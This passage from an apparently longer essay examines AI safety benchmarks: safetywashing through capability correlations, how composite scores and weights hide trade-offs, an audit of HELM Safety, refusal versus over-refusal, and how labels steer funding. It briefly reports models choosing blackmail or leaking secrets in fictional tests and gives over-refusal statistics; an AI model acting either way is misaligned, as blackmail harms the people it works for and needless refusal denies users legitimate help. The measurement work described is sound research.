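BBQ's designers presented the informative versions of its questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind nevertheless reported accuracy on the informative versions as a safety result for its Gemma models. They conclude that a designer's instructions give little protection against misuse, because nobody enforces them.

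The other example is robustness to corrupted pictures. Early researchers on the subject, including one who also co-wrote *Safetywashing*, proposed measures that controlled for a classifier's general ability. One way to do this is to measure how much accuracy a classifier loses, as in the formula from *Machine Learning Testing* given earlier. Suppose that one classifier falls from 80% on clean pictures to 60% on corrupted ones, and another falls from 92% to 68%. The second is more accurate on corrupted pictures but loses 24 percentage points, compared with 20 for the first.

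Ren and colleagues report that later work drifted toward measures more closely tied to ability. Their only evidence is a sentence citing one later paper, on the image model CLIP. They did not count how many papers used each kind of measure, so the extent of the drift is unknown. The change may have been reasonable, since someone who has to identify objects in blurred photographs would be right to prefer the second classifier. But a researcher would be wrong to offer its 68% as evidence of a new technique for resisting blur, because its lead over the first classifier was even larger on clean pictures.

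Ren and colleagues prefer to build the control for capability into the score, so that nobody can forget to apply it. Their example is RMS calibration error, which is in effect the Brier score without its refinement term.

### Correlation across models and its limits

A correlation across models does not prove that two tests measure the same thing. In a discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post about the same results, a reader called shash42 argued that the correlations may reflect the history of AI development. Developers released their more capable models later, when more safety research was available to apply. Capability and safety would then rise together even if they had nothing else in common. shash42 also pointed out that WMDP's correlation would turn positive if developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models,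 even though the test had not changed. A benchmark designer could also lower an embarrassing correlation by including models with special safety training.

In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations establish no causal or intrinsic link and depend on the choice of models and ability tests. The researchers use them as a starting point for predicting which safety problems will remain as models improve, and expect them to change. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, were less closely correlated with scale among weaker models than they were by 2024 (81.2%), and the researchers thought sycophancy might also become more closely correlated with scale.

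Sampling error is another reason for caution. With 26 models, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 63% to 91% for ANLI's correlation of 81.5%, and about −63% to +8% for the −31.4% correlation on jailbreaks written by people. These intervals support a difference between the two tests, but the second includes zero, so it doesn't establish that more capable models were easier to jailbreak. The true uncertainty is larger still because models from the same family resemble one another.

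Later data support this. Wang and colleagues found almost no relation between ability and resistance to three common jailbreaks among 21 models from 2024 and 2025 (a correlation of 0.08), and a weak positive one in a larger group of 41 (0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.60). Their R-Judge results were even less stable. The correlation between MMLU scores and the share of safe records recognised was 0.85 for the first nine models they tested, and fell to 0.16 once they had tested 20.

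Models from different companies with similar scores on two knowledge tests differed in how well they resisted jailbreaks and in how often they resorted to blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. In those scenarios, Mistral-Large did one or the other in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. The comparison cannot identify the cause, but it shows that scores on the knowledge tests do not determine how safely a model behaves.

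A more direct check is to change a model without changing its ability. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes doing this by giving a model different personality traits. If its safety score changes while its MMLU score does not, the safety test probably measures something besides competence, though not necessarily safety. Using the same model for both measurements avoids the problem of history.

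Ren and colleagues say that a low capabilities correlation does not prove a benchmark is good. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero and would be useless.

### Harms that ability removes

If greater capability does cause models to make fewer dangerous mistakes, that reduction is still a gain in safety. A patient who asks a chatbot about mixing two medicines is safer if the model knows the answer, whether the improvement came from a safety team or a larger training run. It seems wrong to call the gain a misrepresentation if the claim is only that the model now gives fewer harmful answers of this kind.

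adamk and colleagues do not deny such gains. Their argument concerns where safety researchers should spend their time. If a problem shrinks as models grow, people working on capabilities will reduce it anyway, and safety researchers can do more good on problems that persist or get worse. They add that during a period when AI systems automate AI research, the computing power set aside for safety may be small, and it would be a pity to spend it on goals nearly equivalent to greater intelligence. Ren and colleagues also observe that an improvement in one respect need not lower the total risk, since the knowledge that helps the patient may come with knowledge that helps a poisoner.

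The claim that a model makes fewer dangerous errors can be true and important whatever caused the improvement. If a team also claims that its safety research caused the improvement, it needs evidence that the score rose by more than the gain in ability would predict. The charge of safetywashing applies to this second claim and to the wider claim that the model is safer overall, but not to the claim that it makes fewer dangerous errors.

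Leaving such problems to capability researchers is also risky, because a high rank correlation shows that more capable models do better, but not that any model does well enough or soon will. If the best model still gave dangerous medical advice in one of every hundred conversations, a safety team would have good reason to work on the problem, even if a model two years later would do better without that work.

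#### Whether safety should exclude what ability improves

Ren and colleagues go further and define AI safety, for the purposes of machine-learning research, as a set of clearly stated goals that are empirically separable from general gains in capability. This definition is useful for deciding what deserves a separate research budget, but as an account of safety it leaves out real hazards. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's much broader definition, quoted earlier, work that prevents harm is safety work even if it also makes a model more useful.

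Under the narrow definition, whether a topic counts as safety research also depends on the date. Work on avoiding common misconceptions might have counted when models were weaker, but would no longer have counted by 2024, even though a false answer did the same harm. The paper accepts a version of this. It describes safety properties as a list that changes over time, and says the ideal training method would tie as many of them as possible to capability, so that each new model was automatically safer. Complete success would leave safety research, as the paper defines it, with nothing to do, and perhaps that is the right outcome. But in the paper's table, a test that came to correlate highly with capability in this way would look exactly like one that had measured general ability from the start.

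Ren and colleagues classify GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a benchmark for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. They report a 77.7% correlation between GPQA scores and general capability. GPQA's designers wanted questions hard enough for experiments in which people try to get reliable answers from a more knowledgeable system. Such an experiment would have to measure how often the people reach the correct answer. A model's own GPQA score does not measure this, so its correlation with capability tells us little about whether oversight research is separate from capability research. The correlation is still a reason not to report the score as progress on oversight, and Ren and colleagues complain that available tests do not isolate anything more specific than general capability.

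They exempt tests meant only to detect when a model becomes dangerously capable. Scores on a test of hacking skill, for example, should rise with capability, and nobody is supposed to train models to raise those scores for the sake of safety.

### System cards in 2026

Recent system cards, which are developers' reports on a new model's tests and risks, do not count every gain in capability as a gain in safety. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it has released. In the same summary, it raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", which it attributes to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that any skill at cyber tasks probably comes from general capability rather than targeted training,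 and it bases its safeguards on how capable the model is.

Some reports also give separate figures for results that a single score would combine. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests alongside the rate of over-refusal, so a model cannot look safe merely by refusing everything. Anthropic describes the results for "bias and integrity" as comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.8, but reports fewer failed and borderline responses on election integrity.

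Comparing a model with its predecessor does not control for ability, because a new model usually differs in both its general training and its safety training. If a bias score had risen between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the comparison alone could not have shown which kind of training was responsible. A developer could give clearer evidence by testing the same model before and after its safety training and publishing an ability score for each version.

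## What a single safety or trust score hides

Anyone comparing models on several failure types will want one number for each model, and leaderboards usually provide it by averaging the scores. Models with the same average, or composite score, can fail in very different ways. Here are two imaginary models, scored from 0 to 1 on each failure type, with higher scores better.

| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Protects private data | Avoids false statements | Average | Lowest |
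|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The models tie on the average, but B wins if the composite is the lowest of the four scores. That rule resembles the worst-case risk used to study attacks on image classifiers, and it suits a buyer who agrees with NIST that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest part. Changing the weights also breaks the tie. B stays at 0.80 under any weights, but A rises to 0.836 if the first column counts double and falls to 0.76 if the second does. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides which model ranks first.

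The weights matter less when one model is better at nearly everything. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests in nine areas on more than 120 language models, then ranked them again under 10,000 random sets of weights. Models stayed in the same broad tier, but their order within a tier depended on the weights. GPT-5 came first overall, scoring 3.8 points higher than its predecessor despite scoring 21.7 points lower on privacy. If the nine areas count equally, gains averaging about 7 points in the other eight must have hidden that loss.

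The choice of scale can also act like a weight. Deniz and colleagues convert correlations, which run from −1 to 1, so that every test is scored from 0 to 1. A model whose judgements about privacy are uncorrelated with people's therefore gets 0.5 on that test, while a model that never refuses a harmful request gets 0 on a refusal test. The two scores enter the average half a point apart, though each model failed its test completely.

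### Benchmarks as elections

One way to avoid mismatched scales is to use only how the models rank on each task. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. In their example, nine tasks rank three models, here called P, Q and R. They then add a fourth model, S, which doesn't change the order of the first three on any task.

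| Tasks | Order before S joins | Order after S joins |
|---|---|---|
| Four | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| Three | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| Two | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

A common rule counts how often each model beats another model on a task. Before S is added, P and Q tie with 10 wins each and R has 7. Afterwards, Q has 19 wins and P has 16 (Zhang and Hardt print 17, but their rankings give 16). Although neither P nor Q has changed, Q is now ahead because Q beats S on all nine tasks and P beats S on only six.

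In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule of this kind has some such defect. Applied to benchmarks, his theorem sets four conditions. The rule must turn any set of task rankings into one overall ranking, and it must place one model above another whenever every task does. No single task may always determine the result, and the order of two models must depend only on how the tasks order those two. With three or more models, no rule meets all four conditions. Counting wins violates the last one. Majority voting between pairs of models satisfies it but may produce a cycle instead of a ranking. In the first version of the example, P beats Q on six tasks, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five.

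Both defects occur in real data. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen et al., 2026) examines results on the 57 subjects of MMLU, treating measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length as voters. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, which beat GPT-3.5, which beat GPT-4. A search found cycles like this in 51 subjects. On world history, adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the ranking, reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5.

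But Gordienko and colleagues also show that the problem disappears when the models can be lined up, perhaps from fastest to most accurate, so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it. Majority voting among the measures then gives a consistent ranking. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tried, so a benchmark's designers can check whether a sound overall ranking exists.

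Arrow's theorem does not cover averages, because an average uses the size of the gaps between models' scores as well as their order. Zhang and Hardt studied averages by experiment instead. They calculated the effect of replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks every gap on that task by the same proportion. In an average, this is equivalent to giving the task less weight. They then searched for the combination of these changes that would alter the overall ranking most.

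The more a benchmark's tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more its overall ranking could change. The correlation was 0.96 on the main measure, across real benchmarks and a few built as reference points. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six varied tasks, one model could move 86% of the way from one end of the ranking to the other. Even when each task had to keep at least half its correct answers, a model could still move 45% of the way. These figures are worst cases found by deliberate search. Still, safety tests differ in how they rank models more than capability tests do, so a safety average is likely to be especially sensitive to its weights.

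Leaving a task out of an overall score gives it zero weight. SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, has eight tasks, so there are 70 ways to choose four of them. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) reports that six different models can come first, depending on which four are chosen.

### An audit of HELM Safety

HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, averages five datasets into one score. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* whether any part of that score measures a single trait, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of the five datasets looked suitable, but on three of those four the average pass rate was 92% to 94%, so nearly every model passed nearly every question. These three datasets can no longer separate the models, but they still count toward the average. If two models differ by 40 points on one of five datasets and tie on the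 rest, a plain average shows a gap of only 8 points.

The fourth dataset, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%. The audit covered 81 models and 398 questions of three types: direct requests for something harmful, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two language models judged every answer, which passed only if both gave it full marks. Stewart and colleagues then tested whether formulas with several traits per model predicted held-back results better than a formula with one, using much the same method that Desai and colleagues had used on pairs of benchmarks.

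They compared the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the formula gave to the outcome. When a formula gives a model an 80% chance of passing a question, the loss is 0.22 if the model passes and 1.61 if it fails, so log-loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Predicting a 67% chance of a pass every time would give an average loss of about 0.63.

The best formula with one trait had a log-loss of 0.322, while a formula with a separate trait for each of the three types of question had a log-loss of 0.258. The typical probability given to the actual result (the geometric mean) therefore rose from about 72% to 77%. The three-trait formula had the lower log-loss in all five repetitions, each with a different fifth of the results held back.

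Most of the difference seems to come from the copyright questions. Whether a model recites a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with recognising danger. When Stewart and colleagues removed these questions, log-loss was 0.293 with one trait and 0.278 with two. This one-trait formula was simpler than the one in the first comparison and had scored 0.470 on the full set, so the like-for-like advantage of extra traits shrank from 0.212 to 0.015. Two traits still predicted better every time, but Stewart and colleagues do not treat such a small gain as proof that direct and contextual requests test different things.

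The combined score can also create apparent differences between companies. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on overall refusal and looked for questions that the matched models still passed at different rates. Test designers use this check for differential item functioning to assess fairness. It flagged 13 questions, but only one when they matched the models separately on each type of question. They warn that the separate matching may have absorbed some real differences between the companies, since it relies on the same answers.

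The 81 models were whichever ones the leaderboard included, and many were closely related, so another group might show a different number of traits. The results also depend on the two judges and the strict pass mark. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can rank models by overall safety, which is enough for some purposes, but they object to reading it as evidence about any one behaviour.

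### Refusal and over-refusal

The clearest conflict inside a safety score is between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Benchmarks of the two tend to rank models in opposite orders. Desai and colleagues found that using separate traits instead of one shared trait raised AUC by 0.062 for this pair of labels, more than for any other pair. The gain was only 0.021 for two refusal benchmarks and 0.010 for two over-refusal benchmarks. The shared-trait formula assumes that both scores rise together, so it would also fit badly if a single trait, caution, raised one score and lowered the other. The 0.062 gain is therefore better evidence that the two scores oppose each other than that they are unrelated.

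Deniz and colleagues likewise found that models with stronger safety training refused more harmless requests. One model scored 99.3 out of 100 for safety alignment but refused one in three harmless requests.

Some of the OR-Bench results in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) show no trade-off between over-refusal and harmful answers among 21 models whose weights are public. The correlation between the two was −0.03, whereas a trade-off would have made it clearly negative.

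| Model | Harmful requests answered harmfully | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Llama and DeepSeek fit a trade-off, but Qwen did well on both and Airavata did badly on both. With only 21 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate trade-off remains possible. The two studies also measure different things. Hasan and Biswas treat a harmless reply to a harmful request as safe, but a test of refusal may count it as a failure.

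The findings are also compatible if models differ both in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones and in how much suspicion it takes to make them refuse. Suppose a model receives 100 requests of each kind. Under cautious training it refuses 95 harmful requests and 30 harmless ones, and under relaxed training it refuses 70 harmful and 5 harmless. A composite that averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered would be 0.825 in both cases, hiding the change. A model with better judgement might refuse 95 harmful requests and 5 harmless ones. Among models with similar judgement, those that score higher on one measure would score lower on the other, but large differences in judgement could cancel out that pattern.

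Unlike the conflict between fairness criteria, no theorem shows that this one is unavoidable, and better training can ease it. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal used in safety training into a stock refusal phrase and an explanation. The stock phrases had taught models to react to surface features, such as the word "shoot" in a question about where to take a good photo. Models trained only on the explanations refused fewer harmless requests and remained about as safe.

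### Preference training

Researchers can also look for conflicts by changing a single model. Companies use preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback, on nearly all their chatbots. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers more like the preferred ones. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) applied preference training to four small models, using a public collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and tested each model before and after.

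| Quality | What the test counted | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Immoral acts that the model failed to call immoral | 31% better |
| Toxicity | Offensive language in completed sentences | Little change |
| Privacy | Personal details revealed after a request to keep them private | 12% worse |
| Truthfulness | Correct answers to questions that invite common misconceptions | 25% worse |
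| Stereotypes | Agreement with biased statements | 150% worse |

An average of these scores could have risen or fallen depending on the weights, and it would have hidden that agreement with stereotypes more than doubled. Li and colleagues suggest that the training made models more likely to agree with whatever a user said.

The same tendency to say yes might explain the one improvement, which was in ethics. The ethics test asked whether an act was against human morality, and the right answer was always yes. A model that said yes to everything would have got a perfect score for ethics and the worst possible score for stereotypes. Because the test included no morally acceptable acts, it couldn't distinguish moral judgement from a tendency to say yes, so the gain in ethics may be smaller than it looks.

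Li and colleagues used models with at most 7 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones, and a single preference dataset. Later work suggests the mixed effects depend on what developers train for. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that training GPT-4o on small datasets derived from economic theory improved several safety and bias scores, with little effect on factual accuracy. Among newer models, however, Deniz and colleagues found that privacy scores were nearly unrelated to scores for the other qualities. In most of the model families they studied, the newer generation scored worse on privacy but better on other qualities.

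Deniz and colleagues also report a more extreme case involving distillation, which trains one model to imitate a stronger model's answers. Two models built on the same base scored 56.9 and 2.6 for robustness to altered prompts. The researchers attribute the lower score to training on the stronger model's answers without a later stage that corrects the weaker model's own answers.

### Weighting by how often people ask

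An average of refusal rates usually counts every kind of harmful request equally, although people make some kinds far more often than others. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests that are of this kind

The result is an estimate of how often the model gives a harmful answer of that kind, as a share of everything people ask it. The example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and takes the shares from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations.

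| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of requests | Printed result | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate or toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence or extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The main table's results for violence and sexual content do not match the formula, which gives about 0.0015 for violence (0.194 × 0.0079) and about 0.009 for sexual content (0.152 × 0.0593). The paper's appendix lists the two refusal rates the other way round, which gives 0.0012 for violence and 0.0115 for sexual content, so the main table seems to have swapped both the rates and the results. With either set of refusal rates, sexual content is six to ten times as frequent a problem as violence, but the main table makes violence look almost ten times as frequent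 as sexual content.

Weighting by frequency can also change how models rank. In the appendix, Claude 3 Opus has a higher average refusal rate over the four kinds of request than the small model Llama 3 8B (0.85 versus 0.83). But Opus refuses fewer requests for sexual content, which are by far the most common, so it gives an estimated 20 or so harmful answers per 1,000 requests, compared with 14 for Llama.

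This ranking gives an explicit story the same weight as advice on planning an attack, counting each as one harmful answer. Yu and colleagues note that twice as many failures on requests about extremism might cause more than twice the harm, and that WildChat's users may not be typical. The formula also assumes that a model refuses everyday requests at the same rate as benchmark questions, which designers often write to be difficult.

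### Composites built for a decision

Composite scores can help people who have to choose between systems. A hospital that can buy only one chatbot has to weigh privacy failures against needless refusals, and without a published composite it will do so by guesswork. Such a composite can be an index in the sense introduced earlier, so its parts need not rise and fall together. Its designer has to say which decision it is for and justify the parts and weights by that decision. Deniz and colleagues let users set weights to match their own risks, and *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers a method for combining benchmark results according to users' preferences.

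Combining tests can also reduce the influence of chance and of any one test's peculiarities. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine agent benchmarks, instead of using them all on one, would raise the ranking's statistical reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The paper's recommendation to spread tasks applies when the claim is about performance across many kinds of task, because whatever is specific to one benchmark then counts as noise. A buyer worried about privacy needs to keep the information specific to the privacy test.

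Even a sensible index can mislead if its test conditions differ from those the decision concerns. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) combines refusal and over-refusal in an F1 score, which falls when a model answers harmful requests and when it refuses harmless ones. In the earlier example with 100 requests of each kind, the cautious model has an F1 of 0.84 and the relaxed one 0.80. If harmless requests were a hundred times as common as harmful ones, as they might be in ordinary use, the relaxed model would score higher, 0.21 to 0.06, because the cautious model's needless refusals would far outnumber its correct ones.

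Yu and colleagues give an example whose result is in dollars. They estimate what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized chatbot service each year by multiplying five quantities:

- the share of attempts that succeed in getting protected text from the model, 0.6%
- the share of requests that are such attempts, about 1%
- the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, about 0.2%
- the number of requests a year, about 3.6 million
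- the average damages, about $31,600

The product is roughly $14,000. Several of the inputs are crude, and Yu and colleagues claim only that the order of magnitude is right. But a lawyer who thinks one lawsuit per five hundred infringements is too low can change that figure and see how the result changes, which is impossible with a safety score of 0.80.

They also built an index of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. It multiplies the estimated number of conversations by the severity of the problem and by how far the replies fall short of good practice. For suicide attempts, GPT-5.6-sol's estimated burden was about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's, although both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. Most of the difference comes from the estimated share of users, 59% for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude. A health agency could use the index to decide which company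 to approach first, but it would mislead a parent choosing a chatbot for one child.

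## How labels affect funding and the framing of papers

A label can attract funding and credit before anyone has built a test for it. A funder names a programme, and researchers describe their work to fit the name. The best-documented case comes from outside AI.

### Nanotechnology and other big words

Rip and Voß trace how "nanotechnology" grew from an occasional description into a worldwide funding category. The word dates from 1974, and in the 1980s Eric Drexler attached it to a vision of "molecular manufacturing". Most scientists working at that scale called their subject materials science or chemistry. The inventors of the scanning tunnelling microscope won a Nobel Prize in 1986 that people later cited as a milestone of nanotechnology, although the word appeared in neither the press release nor their acceptance speech.

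In 1997 Mihail Roco, an adviser at the US National Science Foundation, called a meeting to bring together scattered projects from several government agencies. A working group then wrote a shared vision, and in early 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Its backers promised a third industrial revolution. Other countries raised their spending to avoid falling behind, scientists used the word "nanotechnology" more in their proposals, and research institutes added it to their names. Publishers had launched 18 journals devoted to the field by 1998 and 165 by 2010. Erik Fisher quotes a 2002 article saying that materials scientists and organic chemists had "transmuted into nanotechnologists", and suggests that the search for funding may partly explain this.

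Once the name "nanotechnology" attracted funding, it mattered who could use it. Mainstream researchers dismissed Drexler's programme as science fiction. He replied that their work was superficial and that his was the real nanotechnology, but he lost the argument.

New journals and renamed institutes show that the word "nanotechnology" spread, but later pressure from funders is better evidence that researchers changed what they studied. A Dutch research consortium that ran from 2003 to 2010 could describe its themes as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor, NanoNextNL, had to relate much of its work to energy, water, health and food, and politicians pressed it to spend 15% of its budget on research related to the risks of nanotechnology.

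In *Steering with big words*, Bos, Walhout and colleagues (2014) studied how such pressure works inside a Dutch nanotechnology programme. By "big words" they mean concepts that nobody opposes but people can interpret in many ways. They followed sustainability, responsible innovation and valorization (roughly, putting knowledge to use). Policy makers hoped to steer research with these words, but researchers' own habits and reasoning worked against the steering. Solar-panel researchers, for example, took it for granted that their existing work served sustainability. Sensor researchers were less sure that theirs did, and suspected that many colleagues were window-dressing to get funding.

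Bos and colleagues also found that big words have different effects once administrators use them. NanoNextNL turned valorization into a rule that every project must partner with a company. Researchers could not satisfy that rule by rewording a proposal, but having a partner did not guarantee that any knowledge reached industry.

Some labels have little influence on researchers. In *Why Do Concepts Matter in Science Policy?*, Schauz and Kaldewey argue that "basic research" was a powerful term that helped scientists defend their independence while promising practical benefits in the long run. But they think working scientists mostly use newer terms, such as "responsible research and innovation", as "rhetorical embellishment". The rules for judging funded work are therefore a better guide to a programme's influence than the word in its title.

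### What DARPA measured as robustness

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, used the word "robustness" in the title of a four-year programme, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*. In its 2019 call for proposals, DARPA asked for defences against people who make an AI system err by manipulating its inputs or training data. It excluded "general noise robustness", along with privacy and ordinary cybersecurity. Its reason was that an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never arise by chance. The noise-trained ResNet-50 described earlier would have contributed little to GARD, even if it recognised blurred photographs well.

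The full title makes this focus fairly clear. The introduction is broader because it also promises systems that are "robust to the perturbations encountered in real-world operation". A reader who stopped there could expect the programme to cover problems such as fog and scratched lenses.

The main measurements compare four accuracy figures for a system:

- N, with no attack
- P, under attack with no defence
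- B, under attack with an existing defence, such as training on adversarial examples
- M, under attack with the new defence

DARPA combined them into two scores:

share of lost accuracy restored = (M − P)/(N − P)

improvement over the existing defence = (M − P)/(B − P)

Suppose an attack cuts a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 10%, an existing defence raises it to 40%, and a new defence raises it to 50%. The new defence restores 40 of the 80 lost points, so its first score is 0.5. The existing defence restores 30 points, so the new defence's second score is 40/30, or about 1.3. DARPA's targets rose over the programme's three phases.

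| Type of data | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 2 | 0.95 and 3 |
| Sound or video | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 10 | 0.95 and 100 |

The first number in each cell is the target for accuracy restored and the second is the target for improvement. The new defence in the example would pass Phase 1 but fail Phase 2. To reach 0.95 in Phase 3, it would have to keep accuracy at 86% under attack.

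The second score depends heavily on how good the existing defence is, so a score can be high because the existing defence is weak as well as because the new one is strong. In the example, even a perfect new defence would score only 80/30, or 2.7, and miss the Phase 3 target for images. The target of 100 for sound and video can be reached only if the existing defence restores no more than about 1% of the lost accuracy.

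DARPA tried to push researchers beyond the easiest test. It complained that current evaluations often used "simplistic measures" with less relevance to security, and that the leading defence worked only against one predetermined kind of change. It asked for at least one test in the physical world in each phase, and gave stickers on a street sign as an example of a physical attack. It also wanted teams to report the computing time and energy a defence needed. It warned that researchers can game a simpler measure, N − M, by using a weak attack, which leaves accuracy high whether or not the defence works.

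The programme also limited its scope by barring teams that built defences from inventing new attacks as part of their research. A separate team would test the defences with published attacks, adding new ones as they appeared and adapting them where necessary. A defence could therefore meet its target and still fail against an unpublished attack.

The products of DARPA's GARD programme match its funding call. The programme's web page, *GARD*, lists a platform for testing defences, a toolbox for attacking and defending models, a set of images containing adversarial patches, and training material on building defences. The funded papers include *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021) and *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021), which both concern protection from deliberate attack. The second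 also acknowledges money from the National Science Foundation and fellowships from Adobe, Capital One and JP Morgan, so its subject cannot be attributed to GARD alone.

DARPA fixed no award sums in advance. Georgia Tech, which worked in a team led by Intel, reported its own funding as $1.3 million. The Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme in the 2024 fiscal year, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Funding clearly went to one kind of robustness. It is harder to say whether it drew researchers away from the other kinds, because DARPA described research on attacks as "rapidly proliferating" before the programme began. A good test would compare what the funded teams published before and after their awards with the work of teams that applied and failed.

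DARPA used the word "robustness" again in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). This programme calls for a red team (a group that plays the enemy) and exercises with uncrewed ground and air vehicles. GARD had excluded attacks on military systems and relied mainly on public datasets and simulated scenarios. Both programmes concern attacks, but a defence that met GARD's accuracy targets would still need testing in a vehicle to count as robust in SABER's sense.

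### Papers that say "bias"

A label can also shape how researchers explain their work to one another. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language-processing systems and compared the harm each paper cited as its motivation with the harm its method measured or reduced.

They distinguished allocational harms, where a system shares out jobs, loans or other opportunities unfairly, from representational harms, where it demeans, stereotypes or ignores a group. The survey also has a category for questionable correlations between a system's behaviour and language features typical of a social group. Some papers fall into more than one category, so the columns add up to more than 146.

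| Category | Papers giving it as a motive | Papers with a method for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harms, such as unfair hiring | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotypes | 50 | 58 |
| Representational harms apart from stereotypes | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
| No clear motive | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

The largest mismatch is in the first row, where thirty papers mentioned harms such as unfair hiring but only four offered a way to measure or reduce them. Many of the rest studied word embeddings, the lists of numbers a program uses to represent words. They showed, for instance, that a program's embeddings linked certain jobs with men, and then suggested that a résumé filter built on them might reject women, though usually nobody had tested such a filter.

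Convenience probably explains much of this. A researcher can download a set of embeddings and analyse it in an afternoon, whereas measuring unfair hiring requires access to an employer's decisions. The pattern fits the claim that researchers concentrate on whatever part of a label is easiest to measure. The label may also contribute, because "bias" can mean either a skew in the embeddings or the unfair rejection of a job applicant, so a paper can move from one to the other without changing its terms.

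The same phrase could also refer to quite different problems. Blodgett and colleagues give three examples of what papers called "racial bias":

- A program's embeddings placed names associated with African Americans closer to unpleasant words.
- A program that rates emotion in text gave different scores to sentences containing names associated with different races.
- A program that detects offensive language rated tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive.

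The first two cases concern how the program treats text about people, while the third concerns how it treats writers, whose posts might be removed. Correcting the first problem does not necessarily help with the third.

Of the 146 papers, about 16% gave only a vague reason for the work or none at all. Another 32% showed no apparent ethical concern, often focusing instead on how well the system performed. Improving performance is a legitimate aim, since a translation program that misreads women's job titles is making mistakes. But counting all 146 papers as research on social justice would overstate how much of that research there is.

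Papers on stereotyping did better than the rest. Several took their methods from psychology, including one based on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. These researchers had a narrower term and an older literature that explained what to measure, though it is hard to know which helped more.

Every paper in the survey is about bias, so without a comparison group it cannot show whether motives and methods would have matched better under another name. Researchers in many fields open their papers with a large social problem and then solve a small technical one. Still, the survey is direct evidence that specialists used one word for several harms, including some they had not measured.

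### Papers that say "security"

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers on adversarial examples had a similar gap between purpose and method. Many of these papers presented their work as a way to make AI systems more secure. Gilmer and colleagues inferred a common set of rules from well over fifty of them. Under these rules, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input, such as a photograph, and may change it only within a small mathematical limit. The researchers then report how often the system still gives the right answer.

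To see whether real attackers face such limits, Gilmer and colleagues sorted attacks by what the attacker is free to submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
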